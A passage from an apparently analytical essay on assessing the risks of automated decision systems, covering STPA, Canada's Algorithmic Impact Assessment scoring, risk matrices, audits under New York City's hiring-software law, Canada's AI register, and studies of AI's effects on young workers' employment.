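Flehmig and colleagues examine an installation that fuels ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI system predicts whether leaking hydrogen will reach a flammable concentration in 200 seconds, which gives operators time to act before an automatic emergency shutdown. They compare a basic design with one that adds a monitor for the AI and a check on its input data. Under the standard formula, the additions typically appear to reduce the risk, because the AI misses fewer leaks. With the new variable, it is unclear whether they do, because operators have a more complicated system to understand and need a procedure for when the AI, the monitor and their own experience conflict.

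The comparison is qualitative, with no calculated value of *STA*, and Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge that it does not formally validate the variable.

An extra safeguard can backfire, as they say, but a multiplier is a poor way to express this. The likelihood of an accident already depends on what operators do, so an analyst can change *fᵢ* in the affected scenarios, much as the benefits example replaced 60% with 20%. A multiplier changes every scenario by the same factor, but better training might help operators respond to warnings without making a burst hose less likely. The ceiling of 2 is also arbitrary. If a warning is the only safeguard against a leak causing an explosion, operators who ignore it could make the explosion many times more likely.

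Flehmig and colleagues accept that the standard formula can include these factors, but they worry that analysts neglect any factor without its own symbol. That is a reasonable worry about how people fill in forms. Requiring an entry on the overseers in each scenario would address it without the multiplication.

### The overseer as a component that can fail

Safety engineers have a more useful way to include overseers. *System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which grew out of Nancy Leveson's work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looks for inadequate control as well as broken parts. It has four steps:

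1. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives instructions to whom and what information comes back.
3. They ask how each instruction or action could be unsafe.
4. They look for the reasons why it might happen.

In the benefit office, one loss is that an honest claimant can't pay the rent because the office has stopped her payments. The reviewer is a controller in the diagram, like the software, and the main control action is cancelling a flag. STPA distinguishes four ways in which a control action can be unsafe:

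- The controller does not take it when it is needed. The reviewer lets a wrong flag stand.
- The controller takes it when it does harm. The reviewer cancels a correct flag.
- The timing is wrong. The reviewer cancels a wrong flag a week after the payments stopped.
- The action ends too soon or goes on too long. The reviewer checks the first page of the file and never reaches the letter that explains everything.

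The last step most distinguishes the method from a form with a box marked "human review". Every controller acts on a picture of the process it controls, and that picture can be wrong. A reviewer may believe that most flags are correct when only one in seven is, because nobody has told her the rate and she never hears how appeals end. The analysts can address this cause with a requirement, such as sending reviewers the outcome of every appeal. They can also require the office to keep paying until the review is over, so that a reviewer's mistake does less harm.

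The diagram should also include managers, so that the analysis covers human command as well as the review of single files. Their unsafe action might be to leave the model running while the share of wrong flags rises, perhaps because the reports they read leave out overturned flags.

STPA takes a lot of work and depends on the analysts' knowledge of the office. It also produces no likelihoods. Flehmig and colleagues point out that the existing literature uses it to identify risks, not to calculate their size. An office could use it to list scenarios and then count or estimate how often each one happens.

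### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal government turns the whole assessment into a score. Departments must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, for systems that make or support administrative decisions. The government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that this includes systems that only assist an officer who makes the final decision.

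The version current in May 2026 has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Each answer carries points. The risk questions add up to a *raw impact score* of at most 169:

| Area | What the questions cover | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, groups the program serves, legal authority | 10 | 22 |
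| System | Capabilities, developer, who is accountable | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | Type of administrative decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Rights, dignity, health, income, environment, reversibility | 20 | 52 |
| Data | Personal information, security classification, accuracy | 16 | 55 |

The other 41 questions produce a *mitigation score* of at most 77. Four of them are about consultation, and the rest cover data quality, privacy and procedural fairness, which includes audit trails and ways to challenge a decision. If a department gets at least 80% of these points, it deducts 15% from the raw score. Otherwise it deducts nothing. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system in one of four levels:

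| Level | Score | Impact | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none | The system |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate | The system |
| III | 51–75% | High | Only a human |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high | Only a human |

The last column follows the April 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which sets duties for each level. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The draft in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) kept the same division and added that, at the two lower levels, people take part in quality assurance and can override the system.

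Other duties increase with the level. In the 2023 version, a Level I system needs no outside review, Levels II and III need at least one expert reviewer, and Level IV needs two, though a department may instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. A Level III system needs approval from the department's most senior official, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of government ministers. Voters can remove ministers, so at this level the directive also meets the argument from democratic legitimacy.

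A department completes the questionnaire when it begins to design a system and again before it puts the system into use. It must publish the final result, so residents can look up why a system got its level, which few other procedures allow. It must also update the result on a schedule, or whenever the system's functions or scope change. Measures added later do not lower the level until the department completes a new assessment.

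The scoring is open to objection because a single mitigation point, perhaps for one more privacy measure, can determine whether a human has to make the final decision about someone's benefit. A system with a raw score of 90 is at 53%, which is Level III. If the department earns 62 mitigation points, the deduction lowers the score to 76.5, or 45%, and the system drops to Level II. With 61 points, it would stay at Level III.

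The weights are also debatable. Questions about data can add more points than those about impact on people. A system with the maximum score for both impact and decision type would have 60 points, or 36%, and would need about 26 more from the other areas to reach Level III. Most systems with such severe effects would probably get those points, since they tend to use personal data. But it's strange that severe effects alone don't guarantee that a human makes the decision.

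A system rated at a low level is exempt from most of the safeguards. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* records an assessment, completed under an older version of the tool, of a system for managing the workload of Employment Insurance, the country's unemployment benefit. The system's raw score of 30 placed it at Level I, which at the time required neither a peer review nor a notice to claimants. Level I may well have been right for this system, but if it was wrong, the rating also removed the requirement for a review by an outside expert, who might have noticed the error.

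### Matching the oversight to the risk

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, use two ratings instead of 65 questions. *Model influence* is how much weight the AI's output has in a decision compared with other evidence. *Decision consequence* is how much harm a wrong decision could do, taking into account its severity, its probability and the chance of detecting the error in time. The two ratings together give a level of risk:

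| | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High influence | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Medium influence | Low-medium | Medium | Medium-high |
| Low influence | Low | Low-medium | Medium |

Each risk level determines a mode of oversight. High risk calls for a human in command, medium to medium-high risk for a human in the loop, and low to medium risk for a human on the loop. For example, software that recommends whether to grant a bank loan has high influence and high consequence, so a loan officer or risk manager should be in command. A model that predicts which students will drop out is rated medium-high, so a teacher or counsellor should check each prediction before acting on it. A program that schedules hospital appointments is rated low-medium, so staff only need to watch for anomalies.

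The scheme is quick, and its basic idea is sensible. EDPS (2026), the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, likewise recommends more formal, robust and fail-safe oversight where the risk is high and allows lighter arrangements where it is low. But the mapping from risk to oversight mode is less definite than it looks, because medium risk falls under two modes, and Kandikatla and Radeljić assign credit approval to a human in the loop in their general discussion but to a human in command in their worked example.

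A deeper problem is that Kandikatla and Radeljić treat command as the highest degree of involvement, although every system needs someone in command. A hospital still has to decide whether to use the scheduling program, and to notice if patients without internet access stop getting appointments. In the loan example, they give the human both the final decision on each loan and the power to suspend the software, but in most banks these powers belong to different people. Canada's directive handles this better, because at its highest level it requires a human to decide each case and, separately, ministers to approve the system.

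The mapping also relies on the assumption that more human involvement means more safety, which isn't always true. In the benefits example, if reviewers checked every flag instead of monitoring, but overturned only 20% of the wrong flags, 3,960 honest people would still be accused. Sometimes there isn't time to check. Kandikatla and Radeljić want a human to confirm or control a driverless car's collision avoidance, but a passenger who has to confirm an emergency stop will often be too late. Where a risk is high and people can't reduce it by checking, the organisation should redesign the system or not use it.

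### How a risk matrix can reverse the order

Grids like this one are common in risk management and usually plot likelihood against consequence. Tony Cox examined them mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) and found that they can give a higher rating to the smaller of two risks.

The reason is that each cell covers a wide range. Suppose the grid above used likelihood instead of influence, with "low" meaning below 10% a year and "high" meaning above 50%. Suppose also that a "medium" consequence harms 100 to 1,000 people and a "high" one harms more. A 9% chance of harming 10,000 people then rates as medium, and a 55% chance of harming 150 people rates as medium-high. Yet the first risk harms 900 people a year on average and the second about 83. An office that dealt with the highest-rated risks first would spend its money on the smaller risk before the larger one.

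Cox found that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It does worst when severe harms are rare and frequent harms are mild, and Cox showed that it can then do worse than ranking the risks at random. This pattern is common. Chatbots, for example, misstate opening hours far more often than they cause evictions.

Adding more cells to the matrix would reduce the problem but not remove it, and few assessors could say whether a likelihood belongs in band six or band seven. A matrix may still be good enough to separate trivial risks from serious ones in a first screening. To rank the serious ones, assessors should write down the estimated likelihood and the number of people harmed, with a range for each, and compare those estimates.

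### Averages and weights

Even a correct overall error rate can hide a much higher rate for some groups. Suppose that 9,000 of the 99,000 honest claimants are single parents, and that the fraud model wrongly flags 15% of them but only 4% of everyone else. It then wrongly flags 1,350 single parents and 3,600 other claimants, or 4,950 people in all. The overall error rate is still 5%, but single parents are almost four times as likely as other claimants to be wrongly flagged.

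Averages can hide severity in the same way. Of the 1,980 people whom the stronger reviewers leave accused, suppose that 1,960 lose €50 in late fees and 20 lose their homes, at a cost of €20,000 each. The average loss is about €5 per claimant. An assessment that reported only this figure would be accurate but would omit the 20 evictions. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the worst harm also fell on a minority of the families who received the benefit. Assessors should therefore report the worst outcomes and the error rate for each group next to any average.

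Someone also has to decide how to weigh one kind of result against another. If the office considers one caught fraudster worth five false accusations, the model comes out slightly ahead even with the weaker reviewers, by 4,000 points to 3,960. At four to one, the same model with the same claimants comes out well behind, by 3,200 to 3,960. No measurement can determine the right ratio, so the office should publish the one it used and show how the result changes under others.

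### Likelihoods with no data behind them

The benefits calculation also depends on the share of claimants who commit fraud, which the office probably doesn't know. Its records contain only the fraud it has detected, which may be much less than the total. About one flag in 13 is correct if 0.5% of claimants commit fraud, and about one in four if 2% do. The office could estimate the true rate by investigating a random sample of claimants, but many of them would be honest people. Until it has done so, it should report the range.

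*Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) argues that teams assessing AI risks mostly score likelihood and impact by intuition and tend to score them too low. People are generally optimistic about their own projects, and the first number mentioned pulls later estimates towards it. Teams also have a reason to avoid high scores, because a high score can delay a launch.

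One proposal would replace such scores with 64 factors that an outsider could verify. A team assessing the risk of a biased outcome would record whether it has tested for bias, whether the application is new, how diverse the affected population is and how often similar incidents have happened before, instead of estimating a likelihood. An auditor can check these answers, which is a real improvement, but they still don't give a probability. The team has to use its judgement to decide how much weight each factor gets, though other people can at least see those weights.

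Some risks have no record of past cases. Chin (2025) observes in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that risk modelling for AI puts less emphasis on numbers than it does in other fields. Chin instead traces the steps from a hazard to an event to its consequences, for example from a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, to the release of the weapon, to mass deaths. Such a pathway shows where people could intervene, even if nobody can credibly estimate the probability of any step. Neither the pathway nor an invented probability would show how much an intervention would help.

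Assessors should at least not treat missing information as a sign of low risk. Canada's questionnaire instructs departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. A department that has never checked whether its data is accurate could therefore get a lower risk score than one that checked and found errors. If unknown answers received the highest score instead, departments would have a reason to find out.

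## Audits of how assessments are done in practice

Researchers and public auditors have examined whether organisations skip assessments, do them badly or ignore the results. They have done this most thoroughly in New York City, where a law on hiring software took effect in July 2023.

### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144 applies to software that scores or sorts candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences by sex and race. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Each violation can cost $500 to $1,500 a day.

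The main figure in these audits is the *impact ratio*, the share of a group that the tool selects, divided by the share it selects from the most-selected group. If a tool advances 60 of 200 men and 54 of 200 women, the rates are 30% and 27%, and the women's ratio is 0.9. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, though other discrimination laws apply.

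For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained 155 students to look for audit reports and notices to candidates as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023 the students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. After checking the students' finds and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit. Most of the sample came from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so the study covers office work much better than warehouses or restaurants.

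The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such a tool, and others may have been waiting for an auditor or have put the report where the students didn't look. Some may also have paid for an audit, disliked the result and kept it private. Wright and colleagues use the term *null compliance* for this situation, in which outsiders can count only the employers that complied.

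Much of the uncertainty comes from the law's definition of a hiring tool. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion people had reached. Two companies can therefore use the same software while only one needs an audit, because the other says its recruiters give more weight to interviews. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

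This is an example of the second flaw Green finds in oversight policies. An employer can avoid the audit by saying that humans make the decision, and no outsider can check how much the recruiters rely on the score.

### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 audits in 44 reports, but they found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies.

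In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found only nine such ratios among 386. The results differ partly because each audit contains many ratios, and the 53% includes every audit with at least one low ratio.

Missing data is a bigger problem than either figure suggests. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far this could change the results. If the tool selected *s* of the *n* known members of a group, and *x* applicants are unidentified, the group's true selection rate lies between these limits:

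*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

The lower limit is the group's selection rate if all the unidentified applicants belong to the group and the tool rejected them all. The upper limit is the rate if the tool instead selected them all. In the example above, with 50 applicants of unknown sex, the women's rate could be anywhere from 21.6% to 41.6%. If the men's rate stays at 30%, the ratio reported as 0.9 could be anywhere from 0.72 to 1.39.

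On these assumptions, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. This is a worst case, since the unidentified applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they resemble the known applicants, the share falls to 28%, which is still high for documents that employers present as reassurance.

Some audits contain hardly any information about the tool. The law lets auditors use test data when there are too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports relied on it. At least one auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores are usually roughly equal across large groups, whatever the real tool does. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. They may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which mostly removes Indigenous applicants.

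The published audits probably also look better than the unpublished ones. According to *Null Compliance*, auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The fine for not publishing can in theory reach $547,500 a year, but publishing a low ratio could help applicants win a discrimination case that costs the company far more.

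### Whether anyone checks

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the auditors phoned the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was advised to take the complaint to the employer.

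The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and how companies posted the results. City staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

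The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why it receives so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the violations the state had identified. The reply about non-compliance is weak, because an agency that loses three out of four calls can't infer much from a quiet phone. (Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that sells these audits and would profit from stricter enforcement, though their account matches DLA Piper's on the main points.)

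Even the state's review covered only companies that had published something. It took its 32 companies from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. The review mostly missed employers that had published nothing, which are the harder problem.

Governments have been no more thorough with their own systems. City & State (2026) reported in August on another of the Comptroller's audits, which faulted New York City for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. A spokesman answered that the city's latest annual report listed a record number of tools, which could reflect better reporting or simply more tools. New York Focus found several high-profile programs missing from the state government's inventory. According to BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight Across New York State*, an earlier state audit found that none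 of the state agencies it examined regularly checked its AI for accuracy or bias. Of these agencies, only the motor vehicles department had internal rules for overseeing AI, and it had exempted its facial recognition system from them.

### Canada's assessments and register

Canada began earlier and publishes more. When its rules on automated decisions were new, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a newspaper report that departments had submitted only one assessment, from the Treasury Board itself. In the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, Deshaies, an official whose team advises departments, said five years into the process that the assessments had improved but still varied in quality. Deshaies thought they were more robust when departments worked with the team, which is optional. That is plausible, but it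 is an official's view of their own programme.

*Is This Not Enough?* (2026) examines the published assessment of a system that sorts applications for Canadian visitor and other temporary visas. The assessment form limits what outsiders can learn, because only nine of its 65 questions about risk ask for a written explanation and most of the others have fixed answers. A reader can find the system's score but very little about how the visa office uses the system or whom it affects.

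In November 2025 the Canadian government released a register of its AI systems. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) read all 409 entries for *Bureaucratic Silences*. The entries came from 42 of the more than 200 federal organisations. Of the systems listed, 86% were for internal use by public servants and 44% were still in development. Almost a quarter of the entries do not specify what data the system uses.

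The register's entries describe the technology much better than the people who operate it. They rarely cover how staff learn to interpret an output or recognise a failure, even for systems that support medical or security screening. Many describe tasks in which errors are inevitable but don't mention errors. The entry for a system that checks identity documents emphasises near-immediate verification "when certain criteria are met" but omits what happens to people whose documents are blurred or unusual. A reader of the register could not tell whether most of these systems have an overseer who meets Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effectiveness.

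Training and overseers may exist even where the descriptions don't mention them. Das and colleagues analysed only the descriptions, and the officials who wrote them may not have thought to include training. It is equally unclear why at least 158 organisations are absent from the register. The OECD calls the register an early version that the government compiled from existing sources, such as impact assessments and answers to parliamentary questions. A department may be absent because it has no AI or because nobody had asked about it.

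A register can also be wrong about the systems it does include, as Amsterdam's is about Smart Check.

### Oversight in US defence software

Some assessments fail because the rules don't require the relevant information. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, looked for such gaps in the US Department of Defense's process for buying software. They invented two programs and followed each through the department's required planning documents. One uses machine learning to recommend targets from images, radar and intercepted signals, and a human makes the final decision. The other uses conventional software to calculate fuel-efficient flight routes.

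For each program they asked whether official guidance covers five concerns. They rated guidance "explicit" if it gives a direct instruction, "partial" if it is relevant but too vague to apply consistently, and "absent" if there is none. The targeting program received these ratings:

| Concern | Rating | What the guidance leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit | Little, provided that the team finds the separate guidance on AI |
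| Data | Partial | Where training data comes from and how well people have labelled it |
| Security and traceability | Partial | Which data and model produced a given release |
| Maintenance | Partial | How much performance may decline before the team must retrain the model |
| Human oversight | Partial | Who checks, and when, that operators can override the system |

The department has principles for responsible AI that call for accountability and human control. But its core instruction for buying software doesn't require an oversight plan, or a review before development starts at which an official confirms that operators can override the system. A program could therefore produce every required document and still deliver a targeting system without a tested way to override it. The same guidance was adequate for the flight planner, because its users only have to check a route that the software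 calculated from known inputs.

Lugo and Davis studied instructions rather than real programs. A careful team could write an oversight plan without being told to, and requiring one wouldn't stop a careless team from filling it with generalities. But making such content compulsory, as Lugo and Davis propose, would at least give reviewers a plan they could reject.

### Would two assessors agree?

A good way to test whether a system's rating depends partly on who assesses it is to have several competent teams assess it separately and compare their results. None of these studies did that, but there is some indirect evidence from New York.

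The state's auditors found at least 17 problems in the audits of 32 companies, while the department found one in the same audits. Some of that gap reflects how little effort the department made, so two careful reviewers would probably differ less.

The impact ratio is better evidence, because it is simple arithmetic with a legal definition. By that definition it can't exceed 1, since it always compares a group with the most-selected group. Yet Gerchick and colleagues found a ratio above 1 in 54% of the audits, generally because auditors differed on which groups could serve as the comparison. If specialists disagree about how to calculate a ratio, they will probably disagree more about how severe an eviction is or whether a risk is acceptable.

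The researchers' own ratings have the same weakness. In Lugo and Davis's study, the author with experience of defence purchasing assigned all the ratings. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, one author did the initial coding and discussed it with the other three, but they did not calculate how often they agreed. Both studies are more reliable about what a text omits, which a reader can check, than about how serious the omission is.

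Agreement between assessors matters most where a rating has legal consequences. In Canada, a single point for mitigation can determine whether a human must make the final decision, so the government should know how often a second team would have scored the same system differently. It could find out by having two teams separately score a random sample of systems each year.

### Assessments that changed something

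Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot is the clearest case of an evaluation ending a deployment, though the city's earlier assessments on paper had not stopped the project.

One employer in Wright and colleagues' survey had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York City in order to comply with the law, but still used them elsewhere. It's hard to call this a success or a failure, partly because the company may have wanted to avoid the cost of an audit rather than any bias. Another employer took down an audit that had shown two ratios below 0.8. It may have stopped using the tool or only hidden the result.

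Counting published audits can miss some of the good that a requirement does. A company that gave up a biased tool because of Local Law 144 would have no audit to publish, so a search of its website would put it in the same category as a company that ignored the law. Counts can also suggest benefits that don't exist. The law requires employers to publish statistics but not to explain what they did about them, so an employer may publish a complete audit without having changed anything.

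Checking whether an assessment changed a system requires comparing the system an organisation planned beforehand with the one it used afterwards. Few procedures preserve that information. Some employers in New York posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

### Are assessments just box-ticking?

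Das and colleagues warn that registers like Canada's could turn accountability into a "performative compliance exercise". The evidence from New York strongly supports this warning. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" although it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports they found explained enough to help a candidate decide whether to apply. Such reports may do harm if they persuade an employer or a court that someone has already dealt with the question of bias.

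But we know how poor these audits are only because Local Law 144 made employers publish them. Without the law, Gerchick and colleagues could not have recalculated the ratios, and the state's auditors would have had no reviews to repeat. Scrutiny has also led to some improvements. The Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* criticised the government's rules for not requiring departments to release anything about the expert reviews of their systems. Under the government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, a department must now publish the full review or a plain-language summary before a system rated Level II or higher goes into use.

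These are improvements in paperwork and procedure. None of the studies measured whether assessing an organisation's software reduced the number of people who unfairly lost a job, a visa or a benefit, and Wright and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination. So the main argument for assessments is that outsiders can check them and act on what they find.

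The box-ticking charge is therefore a better argument for stricter checks than for abolishing the forms. Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any tool that scores or ranks candidates, regardless of how much weight employers say they give it, which would remove the easiest way to avoid the law. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to send every audit to the enforcing agency, so that all audits, including old ones, stay in one public place. Both changes would cost little and make it much easier to see which employers had published nothing. The agency would still need staff who read the audits closely enough to find the other 16 problems.

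## Statistics on effects that no single system shows

Even an agency that read every audit closely would miss some kinds of harm. Suppose 100 accounting firms each buy software that drafts tax returns, and then take on two trainees a year instead of three. Each firm can truthfully write in its impact assessment that nobody lost a job. Yet together the firms train 100 fewer young people a year, and in ten years they may struggle to find experienced accountants who can tell when the software is wrong.

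Other effects build up in the same way. Many organisations can come to depend on the same few suppliers, and a mistake in one popular model can recur at every employer that uses it. A deployer that assesses its own system sees at most its own small share of these effects, so measuring the total requires data on many organisations.

### Which jobs AI could change

An *exposure index* estimates how much of each occupation's work AI could do. In *Generative AI and jobs*, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) built the ILO's current index from Polish job data, surveys of workers, expert reviews and predictions by AI models. They rated individual tasks, then sorted occupations into four levels of exposure. Harrington, in *What ILO's Global Index tells us about GenAI and jobs*, reports that the index draws on nearly 30,000 tasks and more than 50,000 human assessments.

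About a quarter of the world's workers have jobs with some exposure to generative AI, but only 3.3% are in the highest exposure level, according to *Generative AI and Jobs: A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure* (Párraga Pérez, 2025). Clerical jobs are among the most exposed, and women are more exposed than men. The International Labour Organization expects AI to change most of these jobs rather than replace them.

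An index like this shows where to look, but it doesn't measure what employers have done. A task may be easy to automate and still be cheaper for a person to do. In *Beyond Exposure*, Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues (2026) found that exposure alone accounts for 14% of the differences in AI adoption between occupations. Adding workers' productivity relative to their pay and the cost of AI to its users raised that share to almost 60%.

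Exposure also changes as AI improves. Dominski and Lee (2025) tracked it over successive stages of the technology in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 9% on average in the quarter of occupations whose exposure had risen most, and grew by about 3% in the quarter whose exposure had risen least.

### American payroll records

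In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked employment using records from ADP, an American payroll company. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Employment in the whole sample grew by about 6%, and even the most exposed group grew by about 4%, so there is no sign of mass job losses. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups, while it grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people in the exposed jobs in 2022, there are now 89. There would be 110 if those jobs had kept pace with the other three groups, so the shortfall is 19%, up from 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

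Departures did not rise, so this gap came from employers hiring fewer young people. Most of the people affected therefore never appear in the records of the employers that might have hired them. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, which is some evidence that AI is involved.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. By a related measure, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell 18 percentage points behind that in the least exposed, but only 9 points after the researchers adjusted for each occupation's share of graduates. Perhaps the pandemic damaged graduates' education and employers responded. Or AI may replace the kind of knowledge people acquire at college, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

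The exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic. Their relative position has fallen by about 30 points since mid-2020, but the first 13 points only reversed that boom. The ADP figures may not represent the whole country. In a national survey covering 2022 to 2024, the gap was about 2 points, compared with 13 in the ADP data, although the two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services.

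Young workers have fallen behind in these jobs before. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) applied the same kind of comparison to public data from the 2001 and 2008–09 recessions. Young people's employment in exposed industries fell by about 15% and 18% relative to older workers and other industries, compared with 16% recently. Generative AI cannot explain the earlier declines. But older workers in exposed industries also lost ground in those recessions, whereas this time their employment held up.

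### Danish surveys linked to official records

The ADP data do not identify which firms use AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) identifies such firms in Denmark. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, from accountants to teachers. They linked the answers to official monthly records of earnings, hours and jobs.

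They used *difference-in-differences*, which takes the change in AI adopters' outcomes after ChatGPT's release and subtracts the change among comparable people or workplaces that had not adopted AI. If pay rose by 5% in both groups, the estimated effect is zero.

Up to December 2024, the estimated effects of chatbots on earnings and hours were close to zero, and Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out average effects above 2%. In several of the occupations, fewer young people had jobs, as in the United States. But workplaces that encouraged chatbots had not cut young workers' share of jobs more than other workplaces. That share fell by about 0.6 percentage points overall, and adoption could explain at most about 0.14 points of that decline.

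This method isolates the effect of adoption better, but it cannot detect an effect that adopters and non-adopters share. If every accounting firm hired fewer trainees because it expected AI to do their work, the difference between the two groups would still be zero. Economists call this problem the *missing intercept*. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that such shared effects were small, partly because 99.5% of non-adopters said chatbots had not affected their earnings. That is weak evidence about hiring, because everyone surveyed had a job when the sample was drawn.

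### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Both studies found that young workers had lost ground in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with one another, while Humlum and Vestergaard compared workplaces within the same occupation. Each comparison would pick up some causes and miss others:

| Possible cause of the decline | Gap between occupations? | Gap between adopters and others? |
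|---|---|---|
| Firms that adopted AI hired fewer young people | Yes | Yes |
| All firms in exposed occupations held back because they expected AI to do the work | Yes | No |
| Something else, such as the pandemic, hit these occupations | Yes | No |

The Danish results are evidence against the first explanation for Denmark up to the end of 2024. They don't distinguish between the other two, and the American payroll data are compatible with all three. The different periods explain only part of the contrast, because the gap in the ADP data was already large in 2024. The countries may also differ. Meng and Chen cite research by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who found slower junior hiring inside American firms that had adopted AI. AI probably accounts for part of the American decline, but nobody has established how much.

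### What firms and workers report

More direct evidence comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but over 90% reported that it had not changed their headcount in the past three years, according to AI News. More of them expected it to affect headcount in future. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* puts the share expecting a negative effect over the next three years at about a fifth, well above the share expecting a positive one.

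A poll of 1,250 American workers, commissioned by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon in the summer of 2026, gave similar results. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9% linked a promotion or other advancement to AI, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026).

These answers are useful evidence against claims of mass layoffs but much less useful on hiring. Applicants cannot know whether a firm would have advertised another post without AI, and executives may not count an unfilled vacancy as a change. The 3% also represents fewer than 40 people, some of whom may be wrong about why they lost their jobs.

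### Who will be able to check the machines

Loss of skill is harder to measure than employment. Researchers have tested it directly in medicine, but the evidence in other fields is mostly indirect. Many people learn a profession in entry-level jobs, so fewer of these jobs now could mean fewer experts later. But this remains an inference, because Meng and Chen's data don't cover training or later careers.

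In Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish survey, about 35% of the new tasks that workers said AI had brought them involved reviewing AI's output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Employers therefore need more people who can recognise bad output, but they may be hiring fewer of the beginners who would learn to do so. A firm that trains beginners risks losing them to competitors that don't, so each firm has a reason to leave the training to others.

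### One applicant, four employers and one model

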